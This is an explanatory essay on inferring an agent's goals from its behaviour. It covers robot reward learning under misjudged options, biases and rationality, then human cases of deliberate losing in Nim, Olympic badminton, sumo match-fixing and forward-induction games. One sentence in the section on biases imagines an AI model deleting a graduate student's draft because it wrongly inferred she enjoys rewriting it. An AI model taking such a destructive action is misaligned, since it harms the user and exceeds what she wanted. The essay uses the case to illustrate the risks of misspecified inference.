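If the robot overestimates her options, it becomes fairly confident of the wrong goal, whereas if it underestimates them, it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that these are the worst cases in general, provided that the person always picks the best option she has. If the robot assumes she had an option that she couldn't take, her choice may look inferior for her true goal, and the robot then rules that goal out. Leaving out an option that she did have never causes this error, because her choice is still the best of those that remain.

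The coffee example also shows a limit to Freedman and colleagues' advice. The robot's long list includes everything the person could have done, but the robot still concludes the opposite of the truth. In their results, adding options was harmless on average only when the person could take the best path. So it is reasonable to assume a large option set when the agent is skilled enough to do what it wants, but safer to assume a small one when the agent may be struggling.

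The two groups also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that overestimating the options makes an observer overconfident, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to make the robot underconfident. The proof assumes a perfect agent, for whom extra options can only rule goals out. If the agent is noisy, extra options can strengthen or weaken the evidence. In the example of A and B, adding a third option that people who prefer A like just as much lowers the ratio from 7.4 to 4.4, because some of them would have chosen it instead of A. Adding an option that people who prefer B like as much as B raises the ratio, as the second, identical lift did for the colleague on the stairs. Jonnavittula and Losey still found overconfidence when they simulated noisy users, so the effect probably depends on which options the observer adds.

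People rarely demonstrate things they don't want, so a robot can't count on learning what a person can do by waiting for her to show it. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead constructs alternatives that the person could probably have managed, such as the same movement with small random errors or with fewer joystick commands. Her best attempt keeps the cup fairly upright compared with these alternatives, so the robot infers that she wants it upright.

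They tested the method with ten students, who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks, including carrying the coffee. The robot's estimates of what the students wanted were more accurate than those of a standard method that assumes people can give any demonstration, and the students preferred the results. But the researchers had deliberately made the controls too difficult for anyone to demonstrate what they wanted, so the standard method's assumption was false. The study doesn't show which method would do better with people who can do the task well.

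## What goes wrong when the observer misjudges how the agent reasons?

An observer who knows all of an agent's options can still infer the wrong goal by misjudging how the agent plans. An observer who assumes noisy rationality expects only random mistakes, and so mistakes systematic errors for preferences. Suppose a woman prefers a café to a donut shop but goes to the wrong one at random, one visit in four. These errors average out, so the observer becomes surer that she prefers the café after seeing more visits. If she instead gives in to temptation whenever she passes the donut shop, and passes it two times out of three, seeing more visits makes the observer surer that she prefers donuts.

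*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. People tend to underestimate how long tasks take, so she probably wanted to finish earlier. An observer who allows only for random error can't rule out that she overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later. An observer who wrongly assumes that she overvalues immediate pleasures may infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An AI assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

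### Donuts or the vegetarian café?

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. One bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which the agent divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110, but once the 30 days have passed, it switches to the $100.

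In their main example, an agent walks through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Suppose a donut is worth 6, received on arrival, and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 16, received one step later. k is again 1, and delays are now measured in steps.

| Where the agent is | Value of the donut shop | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from the donut shop and 5 from the café | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 16 ÷ 7 = 2.3 |
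| At the donut shop, 2 steps from the café | 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | 16 ÷ 4 = 4 |

The agent sets off for the café and ends up eating a donut. Evans and colleagues call such an agent naive because it doesn't foresee its own change of mind. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and avoids the donut shop. Even if the detour makes the walk two steps longer, the café is still worth 16 ÷ 9, or about 1.8, at the start.

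The researchers then gave their model data on three lunches by the same agent, which ate donuts twice and once took a long route to the café. A model that allowed only for noise inferred that the agent preferred donuts. It had to treat the café trip as a random error, so its predictions of future lunches were very uncertain. The joint model could also explain the long detour as a precaution by an agent that finds donuts hard to resist. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and this probability rose when the researchers assumed from the start that very noisy agents were less likely.

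Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This suggests that people don't simply count choices, since counting would favour donuts. The result is weaker evidence that they reason like the joint model, because 54% of such a small group is hard to distinguish from an even split.

In another experiment, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had already seen it go to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation when it stopped for a donut, and avoiding temptation as the best when it took the long way round. Other participants, who had no such background and wrote their own explanations, more often mentioned ordinary preferences or false beliefs. One suggested that the agent had taken the long route because it wanted noodles, then settled for the café when it found the noodle shop on the way closed.

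The joint model also rated temptation below these other explanations, because temptation explains the behaviour only within a narrow range of values. In the numerical example, the café must be worth more than 10.5 for a naive agent to set off towards it, but less than 24 for the agent to stop at the donut shop. Bayes' rule favours explanations that would produce the observed behaviour under a wider range of values.

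### When inference is worse than no inference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much harm it does to assume the wrong planner. They simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. With real people, they couldn't have checked the observer's answers, because they wouldn't have known the people's true goals. Their main measure was log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true goal, averaged over many cases. An observer who is certain of the true goal scores 0, and one who gives even odds to two goals scores 0.69.

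When the observer assumed that a biased agent was noisily rational, its inference could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. One grid world had a reward close to the agent and another further away. An agent that planned at most four steps ahead didn't consider the far reward, so it went to the near one. The observer inferred that the near reward was worth about as much as the far one, or more.

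Misjudging how the agent reasons can leave an observer with less accurate beliefs than if they had never seen its choice. Suppose the far reward is larger half the time, but the agent always goes to the near one. The choice is then no evidence about which reward is larger. An observer who assumes noisy rationality, with a scaled value gap of 2, still becomes 88% sure that the near reward is larger. This observer's log loss averages 1.13, compared with 0.69 for someone who never saw the choice and gives each reward a 50% chance of being larger.

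Chan and colleagues also found that a biased agent can reveal more about its goal than a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. They simulated a driver behind another car, with four possible goals that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the goal, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if speed didn't matter much, but otherwise overtook the car in front by going off the road, so the observer could learn something about the goal from the driver's choice.

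With four equally likely goals, an observer who has seen nothing scores 1.39, where lower is better. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead improved the score only to 1.38. Watching the driver who planned three steps ahead improved it to 0.69, the score for narrowing four goals to two.

In 20 randomly generated environments, the researchers also found that every bias they tried except one, a distorted response to gains and losses, was more informative about the agent's goal than perfect rationality at some strength. Many were less informative at other strengths. The observer needs a precise model of the bias to get the full benefit, but one who knew the type of bias and misjudged its strength often still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

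### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Suppose the agent's true goal is R and its true planner is g, but the observer assumes a planner f. With enough data, the observer settles on some goal R′ that satisfies:

f(R′) = g(R)

The mistake is harmless if R′ and R agree on whatever the observer needs to know. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers two standards for this agreement. The weaker requires both goals to have the same best strategies, and the stronger requires them to rank all strategies in the same order.

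An observer who assumes perfect rationality provably can't be sure of identifying even the best strategies if that assumption is wrong in any way. Assuming noisy rationality tolerates much more error. The observer will still identify the best strategies correctly as long as, in every situation, the agent takes the best action more often than any other, even if its errors don't follow the exponential formula. The person who eats donuts two times out of three fails this condition. To get the whole ranking right, the observer can be wrong only about β, because a wrong β just rescales the inferred goal.

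None of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what the agent's actions lead to. The discount factor matters because potential shaping is harmless only if it uses the correct γ. If the observer assumes γ₁ and the truth is γ₂, shaping with a potential Φ adds this to the reward for each step:

[γ₂ × Φ(next) − Φ(current)] + (γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(next)

The part in brackets is harmless, but the rest is a bonus for arriving somewhere. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the true one is 0.98, and Φ is 1,000 at the café and 0 elsewhere. Ann values the lake at 6 and the café at 4, but the bonus for arriving at the café is 10, which is enough to reverse her preference. The observer can't detect this bonus in the behaviour and believes it makes no difference. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount factor can have a large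 effect.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error in an inferred goal on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true goals rank all strategies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that the inferred goal is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, and that a small error in the agent's observed choice frequencies can lead to an error close to 1.

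This second result is less alarming than it looks, because the scale ignores how much is at stake. Suppose one walker very slightly prefers the lake and chooses it 50.1% of the time, while another very slightly prefers the café and chooses the lake 49.9% of the time. An observer could easily confuse the two, and on this scale that counts as a complete reversal, even though neither walker would much mind going to the wrong place.

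These are all worst cases over every possible goal, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate goals could remove some of them. For example, if only a single step can earn a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which strategy is best.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies to agents with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observations, there is a possible agent that behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, but whose goal differs from the one the observer infers by more than 70% of the largest distance between any two candidate goals. They constructed this agent by changing its choice probabilities at precisely the actions that appear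 in the data, and real people are unlikely to be biased in that way.

The optimistic result is that, under two conditions:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average difference between true and assumed behaviour

Halving the difference in behaviour halves the bound on the squared error. The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. c is larger when the agent's choice probabilities depend more sharply on its goal.

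The first condition is that exactly one goal fits the data best. The second, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes an agent who already prefers it switch to something else. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, improving the chocolate shouldn't make her choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this condition, though they give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

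They prove that when the discount factor is wrong, the difference in behaviour is at most proportional to the size of the error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, because their proof depends on an ambiguity that the first condition excludes. If only one goal fits best, the observer can't confuse a goal with a shaped version of it. Skalse and Abate object that several goals fit equally well in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between goals, because two goals can be close by that measure and still rank strategies in opposite orders.

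The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, it guarantees only that the divergence is at most 400, which two completely different ways of behaving could easily satisfy.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In simulated grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, the inferred goal became steadily more accurate as the assumed behaviour came closer to the true behaviour. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players and used it as the true planner, and again a better model led to a better estimate of the goal. But the observer already knew everything about the goal except one number, which was the position of the landing pad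 in the game and the size of one reward in the grids. The results suggest that small errors are tolerable in such cases, but provide much less evidence about observers who start with a wide range of possible goals.

### Learning the biases from behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. An alternative to specifying the planner is to learn it from data, as Shah and colleagues tried to do. An observer can't separate the planner from the goal using the strategy alone, so Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's goal in some of those tasks, or that the agent is close to rational.

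They trained a neural network to imitate how the agent plans, then searched for the goal that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated agent moving through grids. One was a perfect agent, five had systematic biases, and the other six were the same agents with random errors added. The score is the reward that someone could earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

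| What the observer did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner and goals together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner and goals together, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned imprecisely. When the agent was perfect, an observer with an exact model of rational planning scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known goals. The exact model also scored at least 96% for four of the five biased agents without random errors, and 87.5% for the short-sighted one. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming rationality often works in these grids because the agent eventually reaches the best square, which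 is all the observer needs to identify. Random errors lowered the exact model's score far more than most of the biases did, to 8.7% for an agent that was otherwise perfect.

The last row of the table shows why an inferred goal shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts the agent's moves. With a perfect agent, the network that had no starting point inferred almost useless goals, even though it predicted 72% of the agent's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started from a rational planner.

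### Ice on the road and missing blood pressures

More recent work looks at particular ways an agent's view of the situation differs from the observer's. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who can't attend to everything. In their model, a driver chooses which objects to think about by weighing how much thinking about each one improves the plan against the effort of keeping it in mind. Drivers may also have habits, so someone who learned to drive in southern California might ignore ice.

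The researchers simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice and drove over it without expecting to slip. They then tried to explain the driving with standard reward inference, which assumes that the driver sees everything. The observer could suppose that the driver enjoyed driving on ice, especially between traffic cones, and could adjust the noise and the discount factor, but even the best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed mainly the first and sometimes never reached the destination.

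Banerjee and colleagues' own method takes the goal as known and infers the driver's habits of attention. It recovered habits concerning ice and cones well, but those concerning parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car is bad enough that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their habits, so their behaviour gives little evidence of those habits. The method also worked with simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving for each driver. The researchers haven't yet tested it on human drivers or used it to infer goals and attention together.

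Sometimes the agent knows more than the observer. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the hospital's data doesn't include blood pressure. An observer with only this data would conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, even though they chose correctly every time.

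Benac and colleagues calculate the smallest amount of missing information that would make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. They first find the goal that best explains the decisions from the recorded data. They then keep that goal fixed and add the smallest adjustments, one set per patient, that account for the decisions it doesn't explain. Large adjustments suggest that important information is missing, but they don't identify it. The calculation also assumes that the doctors are experts. If the doctors had made mistakes, the observer would wrongly conclude that the data was incomplete.

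### Overrating and underrating the agent

Even if none of the available agents is an expert, an observer may still be able to narrow down their goal by combining their behavior. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the observer knows only an upper limit on how far each agent falls short of the best possible result. Suppose one walker always goes to the lake, and the observer knows that this choice is at most 4 points worse than the best one. The observer can then rule out any goal under which another destination is worth over 4 points more than the lake. If a second walker always goes to the café, the observer can rule out further goals in the same way, keeping only those that fit both walkers' choices.

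Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied agents can narrow the set to goals under which the best strategy is optimal or nearly so, even if none of the agents comes close to following it. This requires fairly tight limits. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which methods based on noisy rationality, or on ranking the agents by skill, keep a fixed error that their own method avoids.

It is safer to underrate an agent's rationality than to overrate it. If a museum is really worth 3 more than the lake, a limit of 4 keeps the true goal on the list. A limit of 10 also keeps it but rules out fewer alternatives. With a limit of 2, the observer overrates the walker's rationality and rules out the true goal.

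With unlimited data, a wrong value for the rationality parameter β only rescales the inferred goal, as Skalse and Abate showed. With only a few choices, it also affects how confident the observer becomes. Suppose an agent has one of two equally likely goals and makes a single choice between two options. The options differ in value by 1 and the true β is 2, so the agent has an 88% chance of picking the better one.

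| β the observer assumes | Probability given to the goal that the choice suggests | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.43 |
| 2 (correct) | 88% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.72 |

A small error in β does little harm in either direction, and assuming β = 3 is slightly better than assuming β = 1. But assuming twice the true β does about twice as much harm as assuming half of it, and an observer who assumes β = 6 would do better to ignore the choice. When the agent makes a mistake, which happens 12% of the time, this observer is almost certain of the wrong goal. An observer who underrates the agent learns less from the choice than they could, but on average never does worse than someone who didn't see it.

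## What does an apparently losing move show?

Observers can mistake an ordinary slip for evidence of an unusual goal if they overestimate an agent's reliability, or dismiss a deliberate loss as a slip if they underestimate it. Suppose two people who know the rules are playing normal Nim, where whoever takes the last counter wins. One of them faces heaps of 1, 1 and 4 and could win by taking all four counters from the largest heap, but she takes three, which guarantees that her opponent can win.

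She may have miscounted. She may have a different goal, such as letting a six-year-old opponent win. She may be playing a larger game in which losing now helps her later. For example, the loser may start the next game, which is for a prize, and the first player can win from most starting positions. Or she may be sending a message, true or false, to someone who is watching. For example, she may want her opponent to think she plays badly so that he will bet money on the next game.

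### Telling a mistake from a choice

With the error rate assumed in the earlier Nim example, a player who wants to lose is 45 times as likely to take three as a player who wants to win. If the observer initially thinks that one player in a hundred wants to lose, seeing this move raises the probability that she wants to lose to 31%, so a mistake is still the more likely explanation. If she does the same thing in a second game, the probability rises to 95%.

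This calculation treats her mistakes as independent, but someone who has memorised the wrong strategy makes the same mistake every time. In that case, the observer needs Føllesdal's test, which is to explain the mistake to her and watch what she does next.

The observer can't use the move to decide among the other three explanations, because each of them makes it about equally probable. To tell them apart, the observer has to look at when the player loses and when she doesn't.

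| Explanation | When losing moves should appear |
|---|---|
| Mistake | More often in hard positions, and less often with practice |
| Different goal | Even when nothing depends on the result afterwards |
| Larger game | Only when losing brings some later benefit |
| Message or deception | Only when the person she wants to influence will find out |

Deception is a kind of larger game, since the player benefits only from what happens later. But the benefit depends on what somebody comes to believe, as when a poker player bets timidly to hide a good hand. If the person being deceived isn't watching, the player has no reason to lose on purpose.

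### Badminton players who tried to lose

On 31 July 2012, spectators at the London Olympics booed women's doubles badminton matches in which both sides seemed to be trying to lose. WGBH (2012) quoted a report that the Chinese top seeds and their South Korean opponents regularly served into the net or hit wide, apparently on purpose. The next day the Badminton World Federation disqualified both pairs, as well as another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair. Its *London 2012* (2012) lists "not using one's best efforts to win a match" as one of the charges.

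Mistakes are a poor explanation, because players this good rarely miss a serve. Suppose a player who wants to win hits one serve in 50 into the net, and a player who wants to lose hits half of them there. A serve into the net is then 25 times as likely to come from a player who wants to lose, while a good serve is only about twice as likely to come from one who wants to win.

The errors were probably so obvious because neither pair wanted to win. A pair that wants to lose to opponents who are trying to win can play slightly worse than usual, and people may not notice. If the opponents also want to lose, the pair has to make errors that the opponents can't undo, such as serving into the net.

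The pairs didn't have a lasting wish to lose, either. Both pairs in the match that WGBH described had already qualified for the next round, which they could hardly have done without trying to win earlier matches. The value of winning had changed. According to The Independent, the federation had introduced a group stage for these Olympics, and the players were trying to avoid stronger teams in the next round. Associated Press' *Controversy hits Olympic badminton* (2012) adds that a powerful Chinese pair had just lost unexpectedly, so a defeat now offered a better position in the next phase.

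Suppose a pair would beat a weaker opponent in the next round with probability 0.8 and a stronger one with probability 0.4. If the winner of the group match meets the stronger opponent and the loser meets the weaker one, losing doubles the pair's chance of going further. A pair that wants a medal then has a reason to lose. An observer who saw only this match could correctly infer that the players wanted to lose it, but would be wrong to conclude that they didn't care about winning the tournament.

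The Conversation partly blamed the federation's draw and suggested scheduling matches to remove the incentive to lose. This remedy makes sense only if the larger game explains the losses, since players who liked losing would do so under any schedule. The players' own accounts might have helped too, but the players had a reason to deny the charge. The BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012) reports that the federation rejected a South Korean appeal and that Indonesia withdrew its own.

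### Sumo wrestlers who needed one more win

A sumo wrestler can lose on purpose to an opponent who wants to win without doing anything as obvious as serving into the net. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, therefore looked for thrown matches in the results of more than 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000.

Each wrestler in a top-level sumo tournament fights 15 bouts, one a day. He rises in the rankings if he wins at least eight and falls otherwise. An extra win usually moves him up about three places, but the eighth moves him up about 11. Duggan and Levitt estimated that each place was worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins on the last day could therefore gain about $33,000 by winning, while an opponent who already had eight would give up only about $9,000 by losing. Both could be better off if the opponent lost and the winner compensated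 him.

If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. In fact, 12.2% finished with seven and 26.0% with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win beat opponents who didn't need one about 25 percentage points more often than expected.

If fixing explains the whole excess, about half of these last-day bouts were fixed. The wrestler who needs the win wins all the fixed bouts and half of the others, or 75% in total. When he wins, the probability that his opponent threw the bout is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two-thirds. This is strong evidence about wrestlers as a group, but it leaves considerable doubt about any one of them.

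A wrestler with more to gain may win more often because he tries harder, even if his opponent is also doing his best. Extra effort and deliberate losing both predict the extra wins, so Duggan and Levitt looked at what happened when the same two wrestlers met again. The next table shows how the chance of winning changed for the wrestler who had needed the win, compared with the same pair's earlier bouts. It covers bouts from the last three days of a tournament.

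| Meeting | If he won the bout he needed | If he lost it |
|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | +1.9 points | −3.5 points |
| First meeting afterwards | −7.9 points | −4.0 points |
| Second meeting afterwards | +2.8 points | −3.9 points |

Wrestlers who had won the bout they needed did much worse the next time they met the same opponent, then returned to normal. Those who had lost it showed no such dip. One would expect this pattern if the winner repaid the favour by losing the next time. Extra effort in the first bout would not explain why a wrestler did badly against the same man months later, or why this happened only after a win.

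Other results also count against effort as the explanation. The extra wins disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match-fixing. They also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a special prize and so had more to lose. Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win was 26 percentage points more likely to win than usual. Bouts involving a supposedly honest wrestler showed no significant excess of wins, although honest wrestlers presumably also try harder when more is at stake.

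The opponents might have had a different goal, such as helping a colleague, but Duggan and Levitt thought this unlikely because losing was expensive. The rematches also suggest repayment, although a grateful wrestler might return a favour without any agreement. Duggan and Levitt estimated that the winners gave back only about two-thirds of the extra wins in the next meeting, so they concluded that wrestlers must also have received some other payment, perhaps cash. They had no direct evidence of it.

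### Giving up a sure payoff to send a message

The opponents in sumo wanted to hide what they were doing, but sometimes a player accepts an apparent loss so that somebody else will see it and draw a conclusion. The game theorists Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed this idea, called forward induction, in 1986. Players who use it look for a rational explanation of one another's past moves and use that explanation to predict what comes next.

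Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, tested it with the following game. The first player can end the game by taking 7 points, which gives her partner 4, or she can give up the 7 points and enter a second stage. In that stage, both players propose a division at the same time without talking. If the proposals match, the players get the points they agreed on. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

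| | Partner proposes 9 and 3 | Partner proposes 6 each |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant proposes 9 and 3 | Entrant 9, partner 3 | 0 each |
| Entrant proposes 6 each | 0 each | 6 each |

The obvious solution to the second stage, considered alone, is to share equally. A first player who expects this should take the 7 points. If she enters instead, her partner may at first think she has made a mistake, because she has given up 7 points for a game that seems to be worth 6.

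Forward induction gives a different answer. An entrant who proposes the equal division gets at most 6, so a rational player who wants points would never enter with that plan. If she does enter, she must intend to propose the division that gives her 9. Her partner should agree, because 3 points are better than none. If she expects her partner to follow this reasoning, she should enter and collect the 9 points.

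Giving up the 7 points signals her goal because it would be a waste for anyone who planned to share equally. If she had only announced that she wanted 9 points, her partner would have had less reason to believe her, since she could say that without giving up any points.

### Do people understand the message?

In Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment, 154 students in Bonn played the game repeatedly in 1989 and 1990. The first player took the 7 points in 88% of games. Fewer than 2% ended as forward induction predicts, with the first player entering and both players proposing the unequal division.

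The entrants' choices suggest that giving up the 7 points did indicate something about their plans. First players proposed the unequal division 57% of the time after giving up the points, compared with 11% when chance sent them straight to the second stage, with no sure payoff to give up. Their partners' choices changed much less, with proposals of the unequal division rising from 4% when there had been no sure payoff to 18% when the first player had given one up.

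Most of the partners did the sensible thing, though they may look slow to understand. A partner gets 3 points for matching an unequal proposal and 6 for matching an equal one, so agreeing to the unequal division earns more on average only if the entrant will propose it more than two-thirds of the time. At a rate of 57%, agreeing earns an average of 1.7 points, while insisting on equality earns 2.6.

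The forward induction argument rules out entering and then proposing an equal division, but 43% of entrants did this. Some may have made a mistake, particularly in the early rounds, when many students were still learning the game. Others may have had a different goal. Someone who dislikes inequality may prefer 6 points each to 7 for herself and 4 for her partner, and could rationally enter to share. Her partner can't tell from her entry whether she wants a larger share or an equal one.

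Some partners also care about fairness and would rather get nothing than accept 3 points while someone else gets 9. If more than two-ninths of partners feel this way, an entrant who tries for 9 points will average fewer than the 7 she gave up. Balkenborg and Nagel cite an estimate of 40–70% from other bargaining experiments. So even a selfish first player who understood forward induction perfectly would have been right to take the 7 points.

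Other experiments used a coordination game in which the two players prefer different outcomes and neither outcome pays them equally, so fairness doesn't favor either one. *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games (1993)* found only limited support for forward induction in such a game. Giving one player the option of a sure payoff did change how people played, but partly because singling out that player drew attention to their preferred outcome. So a partner who gives way may not have inferred anything about the entrant's intentions.

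Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), in *Forward induction*, collected detailed reports from people about their reasoning while playing a game of this kind. Many reports showed an excellent understanding of the argument, and those players were more likely to act on it than players who gave other reasons. A small fraction understood the argument but didn't trust others to understand it. These players might take the sure payoff, and an observer who saw only that choice could wrongly conclude that they hadn't thought of the argument.

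Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2003) tested a business version, in which an established firm can pay for extra capacity before a rival decides whether to enter its market. The established firm tended to keep the market, contrary to the forward induction argument. The players seemed to think that moving first was an advantage in itself, so the firm didn't need to commit itself by paying for capacity.

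People's reasoning fits the theory better when they have good grounds to think the other player is rational. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, participants played against a computer that often made an unexpected opening move. The researchers told them that the computer was doing the best it could, given some belief about how they would play. Participants tended to respond as if the computer was seeking a larger prize than the one it had given up. In most experiments, players are not told that their partner is rational and have to assume it for themselves.

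### What to believe after a move no rational player makes

Under forward induction, an observer explains a surprising move as a deliberate choice where possible. Backward induction, the method that solves Connect Four from its final positions, considers only what the players should do next, regardless of how they reached a position. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that backward induction makes sense if unexpected moves are slips, while forward induction makes sense if they are deliberate attempts to influence the other player. The two methods can therefore lead to different interpretations of the same move.

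The standard example is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Players take turns to stop the game or let it continue, and continuing tends to increase the total they share. In this short version, Nina moves first, Omar second and Nina third:

| How the game ends | Nina gets | Omar gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nina stops at the first move | 2 | 1 |
| Omar stops at the second move | 1 | 4 |
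| Nina stops at the third move | 5 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 6 |

At the third move, Nina gets 5 by stopping and 4 by continuing, so she should stop. Omar can predict this at the second move, where he gets 4 by stopping and would get 3 by continuing, so he should stop. Nina can predict that too, so she should stop at the first move and take 2, although both players would do better if the game reached the third move.

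Now suppose Nina continues at the first move. According to the argument, a rational player wouldn't have done this. If she is careless or generous, she may continue again at the third move and give Omar 6. He should continue at the second move if he thinks the chance of this is more than one in three.

This creates a problem for the original argument. If Omar might respond in this way, Nina has a good reason to continue. Stopping gives her 2, while continuing gives her 5 if he continues and 1 if he stops, so continuing is better if she thinks the chance that he will continue is more than one in four. But if she continued for that reason, she is rational after all and will stop at the third move, so Omar should stop now.

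The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden called this problem "the backward induction paradox" in 1989. Backward induction seems to rest on common belief in rationality: both players are rational, both believe this, both believe that they both believe it, and so on. Pettit and Sugden argued that the players can start with this belief but can't count on keeping it after an unexpected move. Nina therefore can't use it to work out how Omar would respond if she continued.

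Omar can still believe that Nina is rational and expects him to continue. But he can't believe that she is rational, thinks he is rational, and thinks he believes her to be rational, because then she would have expected him to stop. The economist Philip Reny showed in the early 1990s that in all but a small class of games like this, the players can't maintain common belief in rationality at every position they might reach.

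So Omar may learn very little about Nina's goal from her apparently losing move. She may want money as much as he does but have a different idea of what he believes about her.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri avoids the paradox by assuming that the players know less. Suppose Omar knows that Nina will stop at the third move, and Nina knows that he knows this, but Omar doesn't know that she knows. Nina still has enough information to stop immediately. If she continued, Omar would be surprised but wouldn't have to give up anything he knew, because he could suppose that she had misjudged him.

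### Aumann and Stalnaker on what would have happened

In the mid-1990s, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction result. *Belief revision in games* (Stalnaker, 1998) argued that whether a choice is rational depends partly on how the players would change their beliefs if something surprised them. "Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory", in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, explains that the apparently contradictory answers in this debate come from different views about how players should revise their beliefs when surprised.

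The disagreement is clearest in a game where both players want exactly the same thing. Nina again moves first and third, and Omar second:

| How the game ends | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Nina stops at the first move | 2 |
| Omar stops at the second move | 1 |
| Nina stops at the third move | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

Backward induction recommends continuing every time, so that both get 3. Suppose that Nina stops at the first move and takes 2.

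On Stalnaker's approach, it can be rational for Nina to stop at the first move even if both players know that they are both rational. Omar may be certain that she will stop there. If she continued, he would be so surprised that he would no longer trust her judgment. He would worry that she might stop at the third move and leave them both with nothing, so he would stop at the second. Nina knows this, so she is right to take 2 instead of the 1 she would get by continuing.

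Aumann's approach excludes this. It requires players to be rational at every position, including those they never reach, and assumes that their rationality would still be common knowledge there. Omar would still know that Nina would choose 3 over 0 at the third move, so he would continue. Nina would know this and continue as well.

Aumann's theorem is correct given his definitions, but they are hard for an observer to apply to real people. Knowledge as he defines it can't be false, so nothing that happens in the game can make a player give it up. People usually have only beliefs about one another's rationality, which they can revise when something surprises them. Stalnaker's approach describes this better, but it requires the observer to know how the players would have reacted to moves that nobody made.

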